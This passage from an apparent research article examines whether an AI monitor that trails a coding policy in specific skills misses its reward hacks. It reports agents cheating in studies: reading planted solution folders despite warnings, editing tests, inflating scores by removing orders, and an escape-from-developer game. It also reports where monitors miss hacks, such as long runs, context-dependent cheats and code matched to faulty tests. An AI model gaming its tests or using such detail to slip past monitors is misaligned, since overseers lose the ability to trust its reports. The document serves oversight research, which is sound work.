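Here *n* is the number of steps the problem needs, and *μ* is the chance that a proposed step is right. The model rejects a share *e₋* of correct steps and accepts a share *e₊* of incorrect ones. The denominator is the overall chance that it accepts a step. For a 10-step problem with *μ* at 90% and *e₊* at 10%, a model that rejects half of its correct steps needs about 22 attempts, while one that rejects a tenth of them needs about 12. Training runs limit how long a model can work, so a model that rejects too many correct steps often runs out of time and gets no reward. Accepting more steps is also easy to learn, because it takes only a small adjustment in the network's last layer.

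A monitor with this bias would raise fewer false alarms but also catch less of the bad work. Lowering the threshold for flagging work could partly correct for that, but would not make the monitor better at telling good work from bad. These models are thousands of times smaller than a typical coding model and don't use natural language, so the result is only suggestive.

### Recognising facts and recalling them

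Programming also depends on remembered facts, such as which options a library function accepts. A model can learn to check a fact before it can recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply the right one.

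The same gap appears in a large commercial model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. A monitor might therefore catch a factual mistake in a field where it could not do the task itself.

When the models were trained further on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. If RL has a similar effect, a policy that gets worse at tasks outside coding may still check them reasonably well. But Davidson and colleagues used supervised training, and nobody knows whether RL on code would do the same.

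When the researchers updated a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Similarly, a monitor that has learned about a new version of a software library could keep approving code that works only with the old version.

### Using a copy of the policy as its monitor

A copy of the policy has all of the policy's knowledge of the task, but it also tends to make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which included GRPO. The post-trained models were better at checking answers from other model families, but they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

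This may be partly because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. It makes fewer simple mistakes, and many newer models also check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. An error in the final answer has often already survived one check by the same model, so a second check adds little.

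Even different models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike. If a policy misreads a requirement, a monitor that is a copy of it will probably misread it too. A monitor from another model family with similar coding skill may therefore be a better choice than a copy.

Developers cannot use a model's score at solving tasks to measure how well it checks solutions. Instead, they can give it a mix of right and wrong solutions from the policy and record how many of each it accepts. If it does poorly, they can train it to check. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a code judge to find inputs on which faulty programs fail. The judge found such an input for 40.6% of faulty programs before training and 62.7% after. Chen and colleagues had some success alternating between training a single model to solve tasks and training it to check solutions.

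### Correct code and honest code

These studies tested whether a model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. A monitor for reward hacking has to judge whether the model cheated, and checking correctness isn't enough for that, because a model can cheat by copying a correct fix or fail after an honest attempt.

The Qwen Team checked one of its own models' training attempts for copied solutions. In 4.3% of attempts, the policy had retrieved material containing the solution, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. A monitor that judged only the finished code would have approved many of these copied solutions. To catch this kind of hack, the monitor needs the policy's commands and information about which sources were off limits. Detecting hacks requires different knowledge from programming, and some strong coders are poor at it.

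A more accurate checker can also be easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise correct mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Training raised the share it recognised from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. Yet when the researchers used checkers like this to set rewards in RL, some of the specially trained ones were more vulnerable to hacking than those without that training. The policy found patterns that these checkers mistook for correct answers. In separate tests, blank characters or garbled text could fool checkers that write out their reasoning. Honest solutions seldom contain either, so a test on ordinary solutions would not have exposed the weakness.

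## Why do overall scores miss a local gap, and what would show it?

A developer will probably want a monitor about as capable as the policy, and the quickest check is to compare the two models' overall scores. Models with about equal scores have average parity, but they can still differ greatly in a single skill.

In an invented example with ten skills, the monitor scores 60 in each. After RL, the policy scores 87 in agentic coding and 57 in each of the other nine. Both models average 60, yet the policy leads by 27 points in agentic coding.

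The average also counts every skill equally, although the monitor mostly checks the skills the policy uses most. If agentic coding makes up 80% of the policy's work and the other nine skills share 20%, the policy's score weighted by use is 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 57 = 81. The monitor's is still 60, so it trails by 21 points on the work it has to check.

### How overall scores work

The simplest overall score is an average of benchmark results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a popular one called the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. With those weights, a 27-point lead in coding adds 6.75 points to the total, and a 9-point shortfall in each of the other three categories cancels it.

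In practice the cancellation is probably less complete, because the categories overlap. The most heavily weighted science test requires the model to work in a command-line terminal, as a coding agent does, so better agentic coding should raise the science score too.

Raschka (2026) gives the category scores behind one model's total. In early November 2026, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. A model with the knowledge-work and coding scores swapped would have about the same total but score almost 22 points higher in coding than Mistral Large 4. The science score may be the lowest because the science tests are harder, not because science is the model's weakest skill. Category scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same tests.

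The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with models that have taken different tests, where a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the basic formula:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

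Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with an *α* of 1, a model one unit better should score 73%. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores.

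The formula gives each model only one capability number, so it fits specialised models badly. A policy with a large lead in coding would score above the prediction on coding benchmarks and below it on others, and its ECI would fall somewhere in between. Ho and colleagues found such mismatches in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

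Arena ratings come from direct contests. People, or sometimes judge models, see two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The usual rating, called Elo after a system for ranking chess players, is a number *R* for each model, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often model A beats model B:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose 10% of requests are about coding, and the policy beats the monitor on 95% of those and 45% of the rest. It then wins half of all contests, so the two models have the same overall rating. On coding requests alone, the policy's rating would be about 510 points above the monitor's. How much each skill counts toward the overall rating depends on what visitors happen to ask.

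### How much information the average loses

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so overall scores are more useful than the ten-skill example suggests. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

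Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related search for the fewest underlying dimensions that could explain benchmark scores. One general dimension accounted for about half of the variation. The second was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on this second dimension were good at agentic tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Claude models.

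These results probably make a monitor that matches the policy's overall score look safer than it is. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the models span many years, because a new model beats a very old one at almost everything. A policy and a monitor with equal overall scores have no such difference in general capability, so specialisation accounts for more of any remaining difference between them.

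Scores may rise together because one ability underlies them all, or because companies work on every skill at once. If the second explanation is right, a long RL run on coding could raise coding scores without a matching rise in the others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* treats the existence of the weaker dimension as slight evidence for the second explanation.

*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose average scores across 12 benchmarks were within 0.4% of each other. The researchers had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 questions and name the skill used in each step, then grouped the questions by skill. On average, Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two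 models at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

With hundreds of skills, some large differences will appear by chance, so Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether the differences held for new questions. They sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in the other questions. This raised accuracy by about 3% over using any one model throughout, so at least some of the differences were real. But these models came from three companies, and a policy and a monitor from the same company may share more of their strengths, apart from whatever RL has added to the policy.

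An average can also hide a difference in reliability. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty models the same questions in five wordings. In about half of the pairs with nearly equal averages, one model did better when success on any one wording was enough, and the other did better when all five were required. Training can reinforce a working hack after the policy finds it once, but a monitor has to recognise that hack every time. The monitor's average may therefore overstate how well it would catch hacks.

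### The jaggedness profile and index

AI researchers often call a model with very uneven skills "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compare the model with people on each task:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\; \min\left(C,\; \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

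Here *x* is the model's score on task *i*, *μ* is the human average and *σ* is the human standard deviation. The result is how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person, or the average expert if the comparison group is experts. The limit *C*, for example 3, stops one extreme result from dominating. The list of these values is the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation over all *N* tasks is the jaggedness index:

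$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0.

As an illustration, Morris and colleagues calculated the index for two Gemini models from just two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. The newer model is therefore less jagged by this measure.

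With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values, so a different pair of tasks could easily have shown the opposite trend. The mathematics score also had little room to rise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15, and a perfect score would have been only 2.50 standard deviations above the average.

An index calculated from many tasks would still not help a developer choose a monitor. Suppose the developer in the ten-skill example considers a second model, whose peak of 87 is in law instead of coding. For simplicity, the table gives the index in raw points, without the comparison with people.

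| | First monitor | Policy | Law model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 60 | 87 | 57 |
| Law | 60 | 57 | 87 |
| Each of the other eight skills | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Jaggedness index (points) | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The law model has the same average and index as the policy, but scores 30 points lower in coding. It would be a slightly worse monitor for coding than the first model, which trails the policy by 27 points. The index misses this gap because it measures how uneven the skills are without showing which ones are high.

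The profile keeps that information, but its limit *C* can hide a gap. If *C* is 3, a policy six standard deviations above the human average in coding and a monitor three above it both get a value of 3. For monitoring, it makes more sense to subtract the monitor's score from the policy's for each skill, without comparing either to people.

### Comparing scores skill by skill

Some of the data for this comparison already exists. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI recalculates a model's ECI from benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics or cybersecurity alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

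Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have had a higher ECI in software engineering than overall. If a developer used another company's model with the same overall ECI to monitor a Claude policy, the policy would probably be better than its monitor at software engineering.

A domain score is still an average, and Epoch AI requires results from only two benchmarks in a domain. In *Breaking Barriers*, RL moved scores on two coding benchmarks in opposite directions, so their average would have risen by only about one point.

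*SkillEval* (2026) links each test question to the skills it requires, then trains a statistical model to estimate each language model's ability in each skill. Because most questions require several skills, these estimates can help distinguish a weakness in one skill from a weakness in another.

Developers can then weight the skills by how often the policy uses them, as in the 80% example. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights skills similarly for professions. Its finance and accounting index gives agentic knowledge work 30% of the weight and business knowledge 25%, based on how often real tasks in the field require each.

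The developer needs to compare the policy's skills with the monitor's during training as well as before it. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring jaggedness at several stages of development and think that RL with automatically checked rewards may increase it. If the monitor stays fixed, only the policy's skills need retesting. But the developer also has to repeat any tests of how well the monitor catches hacks, because its accuracy before training does not predict its accuracy during training.

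The comparison should cover checking answers as well as solving problems. Reading a sample of the failed answers takes little effort and can rule out failures caused only by formatting.

### Planting hacks that a program can detect

Developers can measure a monitor's recall directly by planting hacks themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes building known opportunities to cheat into a task, along with a program that records whether the policy's actions trigger them. Nobody then has to interpret the policy's behaviour to determine whether it used a planted hack.

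In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied this to 89 realistic coding and command-line tasks. They put a folder named "admin", containing the task's reference solution and tests, where the agent could find it. A program logged every time the agent read or changed these files. Five agents attempted every task under each of five conditions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the solution or tests.

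| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 47.7 |
| Avoid a possible vulnerability | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 25.0 | 59.8 |
| Avoid a possible information leak | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 52.3 |
| Do not access solutions or tests | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Do not read the admin folder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.3 |

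More specific instructions greatly reduced hacking for most agents. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning about a vulnerability the most realistic condition, because developers usually don't know which flaws a task has. With that warning, four of the agents still hacked in 12 to 25% of runs, and Gemini hacked more often than it did with no warning.

The figures for runs without any instruction are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the test file and offered to redo the task without it. The program counts this as a hack, although many people would see it as an honest mistake.

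The program also misses any hack that doesn't involve the planted files, so the true rates may be higher. The results don't carry over to other kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues ran four of the agents on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating. The agents cheated on 78 to 100% of those tasks, but on at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the planted-folder tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a single hacking rate can be as misleading as a single capability score.

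Roth and colleagues tested policies, but others could use their published runs to test a monitor. Of the 2,183 completed runs, 359 contain a planted hack, and the access log works as an answer key. The first hack usually came early, half the time in the first quarter of the run, so the monitor would need to read the whole record. If the monitor correctly flagged some other kind of hack, scoring against the log would wrongly count that as a false alarm.

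Recall on these runs would reveal little about a capability gap, because noticing that an agent opened a folder of solutions takes almost no programming skill. A monitor much less skilled than the policy could do it nearly every time. A better test would include hacks that only a skilled programmer would recognise, such as recovering a later fix from git's raw storage, and honest work that looks similar, so that a monitor couldn't do well by flagging everything unfamiliar.

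### Differential item functioning

Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has a method for finding questions on which equally able people from different groups perform differently. If 62% of one group and 48% of another answer a question correctly, the first group may know more about the subject. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes this raw difference from differential item functioning (DIF), a difference that remains when people of equal ability are compared.

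Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss a way to detect it with simple counts. The tester sorts people into bands by total score, then compares the two groups within each band:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In band *k*, *A* and *B* are the numbers of people in the first group who answer the question correctly and incorrectly, *C* and *D* are the same counts for the second group, and *N* is the total. The result is an odds ratio, which equals 1 if the groups do equally well after matching and 2 if the first group's odds of a correct answer are twice the second group's.

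Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, works through a mathematics test with 31 questions and 1,500 students. On one question, 27.8% of male students and 16.4% of female students were correct. After matching by total score, the odds were still 1.86 times as high for the male students. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts such ratios to another scale:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln \hat{\alpha}$$

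It treats absolute values below 1 as negligible, those from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and larger ones as serious. This question's value was 1.45, so the difference was moderate.

The policy and monitor in the ten-skill example already match in overall ability, so the same calculation applies to them. In agentic coding, the policy's odds of success are 87 to 13 and the monitor's are 60 to 40. The odds ratio is 4.46, or about 3.5 on the testing scale, which is far above the threshold for a serious difference. The value for each of the other nine skills is about 0.3, which is negligible, so the method singles out agentic coding even though the overall averages are equal.

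Researchers have begun to apply DIF to language models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares human learners with six chatbots to find questions that are unusually easy or hard for AI. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' results on the same questions in English and other languages. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an average of 31.8% of the questions showed a significant difference from English.

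*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) is the closest parallel to comparing a policy with a monitor. It looks for questions that favour one family of models over another. To find out what these questions have in common, the researchers paired each with an ordinary question from the same part of the benchmark. Two language models then labelled the content of both without being told which was which. Developers could do the same with tasks that unexpectedly favour the policy, and so identify a skill they had not thought to test.

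The method needs many test-takers in each group, but a developer has only one policy and one monitor. Repeated attempts or versions saved at different stages of training could supply more data, but these resemble each other far more than 1,500 students do.

Matching by total score can also hide the gap. If most of the test is coding, the policy's lead in coding raises its total, so matching removes much of the lead that the developer wants to find. The policy may then seem normal at coding and unusually weak at everything else. Differential item functioning (DIF) is therefore better for finding tasks that stand out than for measuring how far behind the monitor is.

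### Small samples and unlisted skills

Testing each skill separately leaves fewer cases for each. If a monitor catches 15 of 30 planted hacks of one kind, its recall is 50%, with a 95% margin of error of:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.18$$

The true recall could be between about 32% and 68%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 385 cases, and policies that rarely hack produce few of them. When Roth and colleagues warned Kimi K3 about a possible information leak, it hacked in only two of 86 runs. Researchers can get more cases by instructing a model to cheat, but these may not resemble the hacks a policy finds on its own.

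Comparing two models on a skill is also imprecise when there are few tasks. If the policy scores 87% and the monitor 60% on separate sets of 30 tasks, the gap is 27 points, give or take about 21. With 100 tasks each, the margin falls to about 12. Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Testing many skills also produces false alarms. Moayeri and colleagues found 332 skills with at least 100 questions each. At the usual 5% significance level, about 17 of them would appear to show a gap between two equally skilled models by chance.

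More testing can reduce these errors, but it cannot reveal a gap in a skill that nobody thought to test. Morris and colleagues note that one American list of professional skills has 232 work activities and a European one about 14,000 skills, and that any shorter list may leave things out arbitrarily. At 100 tasks per skill, the European list would require about 1.4 million tasks, and even that list would probably omit something as specific as searching git's raw storage. Moayeri and colleagues extracted skills from existing benchmarks, but this method cannot find a skill that no benchmark requires.

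Developers can avoid part of this problem by measuring the gap before naming the skills. They could have the monitor attempt a random sample of the policy's training tasks, then look for what its failures have in common on tasks that the policy solves. A random sample reflects the policy's workload but contains few examples of rare skills. If a skill matters in one task out of 200, a sample of 1,000 tasks will include it about five times. The developers would also have to check how the policy passed each task, because passing by cheating would look like evidence of a skill that the monitor lacks.

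## Does a gap in skill become a gap in detection?

Developers who have measured a gap in coding skill still need to know how many more hacks the monitor will miss because of it. The number could be small, since the policy has to find a hack and make it work, while the monitor only has to recognise it, which may take much less skill.

### Elo ratings for policies and monitors

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as a game that either the monitor or the policy wins. Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one for playing the monitor and one for playing the policy. The difference between one model's monitor rating and the other's policy rating predicts the monitor's chance of winning, with the same formula that chatbot arenas use. If the two ratings are equal, the monitor wins half the time.

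A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability *g*, for which the researchers used its rating on Chatbot Arena. They assume that the relation is a sloping line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below *g₁*, a model is too weak to play at all, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Between *g₁* and *g₂*, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points to the model's rating. Above *g₂*, the model already plays as well as anyone can. To test this pattern, the researchers had language models write programs to play a counting game with a known winning strategy, and the programs' ratings roughly followed it.

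If a hack is as obvious as a deleted test, many current monitors have probably reached the upper flat stretch, where a more skilled monitor would do no better.

This model has no place for a policy that is ahead in only one skill. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, adds a specialisation term *s* to the policy's rating:

$$P(\text{monitor wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_P + s - E_M)/400}}$$

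Here *E_M* is the monitor's rating and *E_P* is the policy's. If the two models were evenly matched before the policy specialised, a policy gaining 200 points from specialisation cuts the monitor's chance of winning from 50% to 24%, and a gain of 400 points cuts it to 9%. The table shows that the monitor keeps a much better chance if the game favours it from the start.

| Specialisation *s* | Evenly matched otherwise | Monitor otherwise 400 points ahead |
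|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | 24% | 76% |
| 400 | 9% | 50% |

The term *s* is the part of the policy's new skill that helps it get hacks past the monitor, which may be much less than its lead in coding. If each point of coding lead adds half a point to *s*, a 200-point lead leaves an otherwise evenly matched monitor with a 36% chance of catching a hack. If coding skill doesn't help the policy evade the monitor, *s* is zero however large the lead. Only experiments can show how much a coding lead adds to *s*.

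### The effect of general ability in four games

Engels and colleagues ran four games with up to 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in early 2025. Mafia is a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the monitor decides which is right. In Wargames, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from its developer, and the monitor tries to stop it. In Backdoor Code, a model plants a flaw in a working program and the monitor inspects the result. The table shows how greater general ability affects each side's rating.

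| Game | Monitor's rating | Policy's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the policy's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply |

General ability helped the monitor more than the policy in three of the four games. The exception was Backdoor Code, the game most like reviewing a coding agent's work. Even there, the monitor started with an advantage, and the most capable policies won only about half of their games against the weakest monitors.

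In Backdoor Code, the policy had up to five tries on each of 225 programming problems to alter a correct program so that it still passed its tests but failed on an input the policy chose. If it succeeded, the monitor judged the program five times and the majority verdict counted. The steep rise in Backdoor Code came from more capable models producing a working flaw more often. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the monitor, which is fairly reassuring.

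Even if a monitor's recall stays the same, it will miss more hacks when the policy has more that work. If it catches 80% of hacks and the policy goes from 10 working hacks to 50, the number it misses rises from 2 to 10.

The flaws were simple, and a person could often spot them. The models also planted them because they were told to, whereas a policy in RL discovers hacks through trial and error. As described, the procedure gave the monitor only altered programs to judge, so a monitor that flagged everything would have earned a high rating.

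The researchers also estimated the monitor's chances against a policy whose general rating is 400 points higher, using a chain of models in which each monitors a somewhat stronger one. With the best number of steps, the chance that every step succeeded was 52% in Debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames. The Debate figure is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. These estimates are for a gap in general ability, and none of the games involved a policy that led in only one skill.

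### Monitors of different skill on the same runs

A more direct test is to give the same runs to monitors that differ in skill at the task. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) does this with an invented office task. An agent has to match orders with delivery records, and it sees its score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing required orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. A program replays each run to determine whether the agent cheated.

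Three models each attempted the task ten times. Llama 3.2 3B never succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded twice and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded nine times. All three then monitored the same 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B. These included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. One set of monitoring instructions listed the two known ways to cheat, and another defined cheating as any action that raises the score without real progress.

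| Monitor | Instructions | Cheating attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | List of known cheats | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3B | Effect on the score | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | List of known cheats | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini | List of known cheats | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 |

Changing the instructions made the 8B Llama stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling cheating from honest failure. It either flagged more than half of the honest failures or missed most of the cheating. Gemini caught a fair amount of the cheating with only one false alarm.

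Honest failures are a hard test for a monitor because an agent that makes mistakes can also end up with a score above its real progress. For the 29 honest failures of this kind, Kezendirane calculated the AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random cheating attempt as more suspicious than a random honest failure. Guessing gives 0.5. With the instructions about effects, the 8B Llama reached 0.64 and Gemini 0.80, but there were so few cheating attempts that Gemini's true value could be from 0.66 to 0.93.

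This is evidence that skill at a task helps a model monitor it. But the models also differ in size, training and developer, and any of these could affect how well they monitor. The agent they monitored was much worse at the task than Gemini, so the study doesn't show how well a good monitor works once the policy has become better at the task than the monitor.

Gemini also failed to flag a new kind of cheating that it had correctly described. In 25 scripted runs, the agent raised the share of orders marked complete by adding orders from outside the task to its list and completing them. Gemini flagged none of these runs under either set of instructions, although 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders. In one condition, it also flagged seven of 25 honest runs.

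The 8B Llama, reading a plain log of the agent's actions, flagged all 25 of the cheating runs and none of the honest ones. But every explanation it gave was wrong. It claimed the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had added extra ones. It had apparently reacted to the change without understanding it. A developer who measured only recall and false positives on this exploit would have picked the less skilled monitor.

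### Obvious hacks and subtle ones

A hack in a short program can be easy to recognise. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and test files they could read and edit. Seven language models then judged solutions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, seeing only the problem and the final code. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each missed one hack and raised no false alarms, though GPT-5 is a much better programmer than either. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes.

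However, the solutions to these clear problems included only four confirmed hacks, and the oldest judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed all four. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that got past every check would have counted as honest.

On the nine problems with faulty or ambiguous requirements, even GPT-5 missed two hacks. In both cases, the agent had written code to match an incorrect test. GPT-5 could not see the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake. Access to the tests might have helped it catch the hacks, but more programming skill would not have.

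*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested language-model monitors on coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on single-file tasks, but only 42 to 65% on tasks in projects with many files. A large project gives a monitor more to read and more possible reasons for an odd-looking change. The agents may also have cheated differently in the larger projects, so size might not explain the whole difference.

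Monitoring is much easier when the agent admits what it did. *Truthgate* (2026) tested Anthropic's Sonnet, Opus and Haiku models on impossible tasks, and a language-model judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged five of 202 other runs. The judge did equally well when it read only the agent's final report. A person checked a set of 46 cheats and found that the agent had disclosed every one, and a monitor needs little programming skill to understand a confession. The judge also caught all 140 cheats that the researchers had scripted, some of them disguised, so it probably did not depend on confessions alone.

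Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested a much wider range of hacks. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. When monitors judged one session at a time, the best, GPT-5.2, scored only 45%.

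That score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for honest ones, rather than recall alone. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. On this mix of sessions, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a monitor that labeled every session honest would score about 33%. A monitor can therefore score low because it rarely flags anything. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, flagged few sessions and missed most of the hacks, though all of its flags were correct.

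Opus 4.5 was a leading model on coding benchmarks at the time, so its poor recall suggests that coding skill isn't enough to make a good monitor. But it had written the sessions it was judging, under instructions to avoid obvious hacks. Lu and colleagues had found that models tend to accept their own wrong answers, so Opus 4.5 might have caught more of another model's hacks.

The researchers also checked whether monitors could name the kind of hack they had detected. On a scale from 0 to 1, monitors scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as changing a test or writing code for specific test cases. They scored 0 to 0.4 for hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool, while human reviewers did well on both kinds.

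Better programming skills might not fix these errors. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the monitors' reasoning and found that monitors often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about it. In other cases they treated a hack as merely poor engineering. Gemini made a similar error in the office task, where it described the extra orders but didn't treat them as cheating.

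Newer models still miss hacks in long runs. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench from 169 runs in which agents did machine-learning research. The median run has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. The monitor has to list the exact commands involved.

| Monitor | Share of hacking commands found (recall) | Share of listed commands that were correct (precision) |
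|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 54% | 57% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 37% |

Recognising some of these hacks requires knowledge of the task. For example, an agent may report the best version of the model it trained when the task requires the final version. The command that does this looks normal to a monitor that has not understood how the task measures success.

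Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found more of the hacks than their predecessors, so greater capability seems to help with these runs. The improvement might come from better handling of very long texts rather than more knowledge of machine learning. GLM-5.2 inserted the hacks in 128 of the 169 runs but still came last as a monitor. This is further evidence that a model able to write a hack may fail to recognise it.

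HackBench probably understates how well monitors would do in practice, where flagging a run for review is often enough. Because every run contains a hack, the results also don't show how often the monitors would flag honest work.

For many hacks, including tampering with tests in a short program, recognising the hack takes less skill than finding it. This is less clearly true for long runs and large projects, where the monitor has to know what honest work on the task looks like. That takes some of the same knowledge as doing the task.

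### Comparisons, rules and tests

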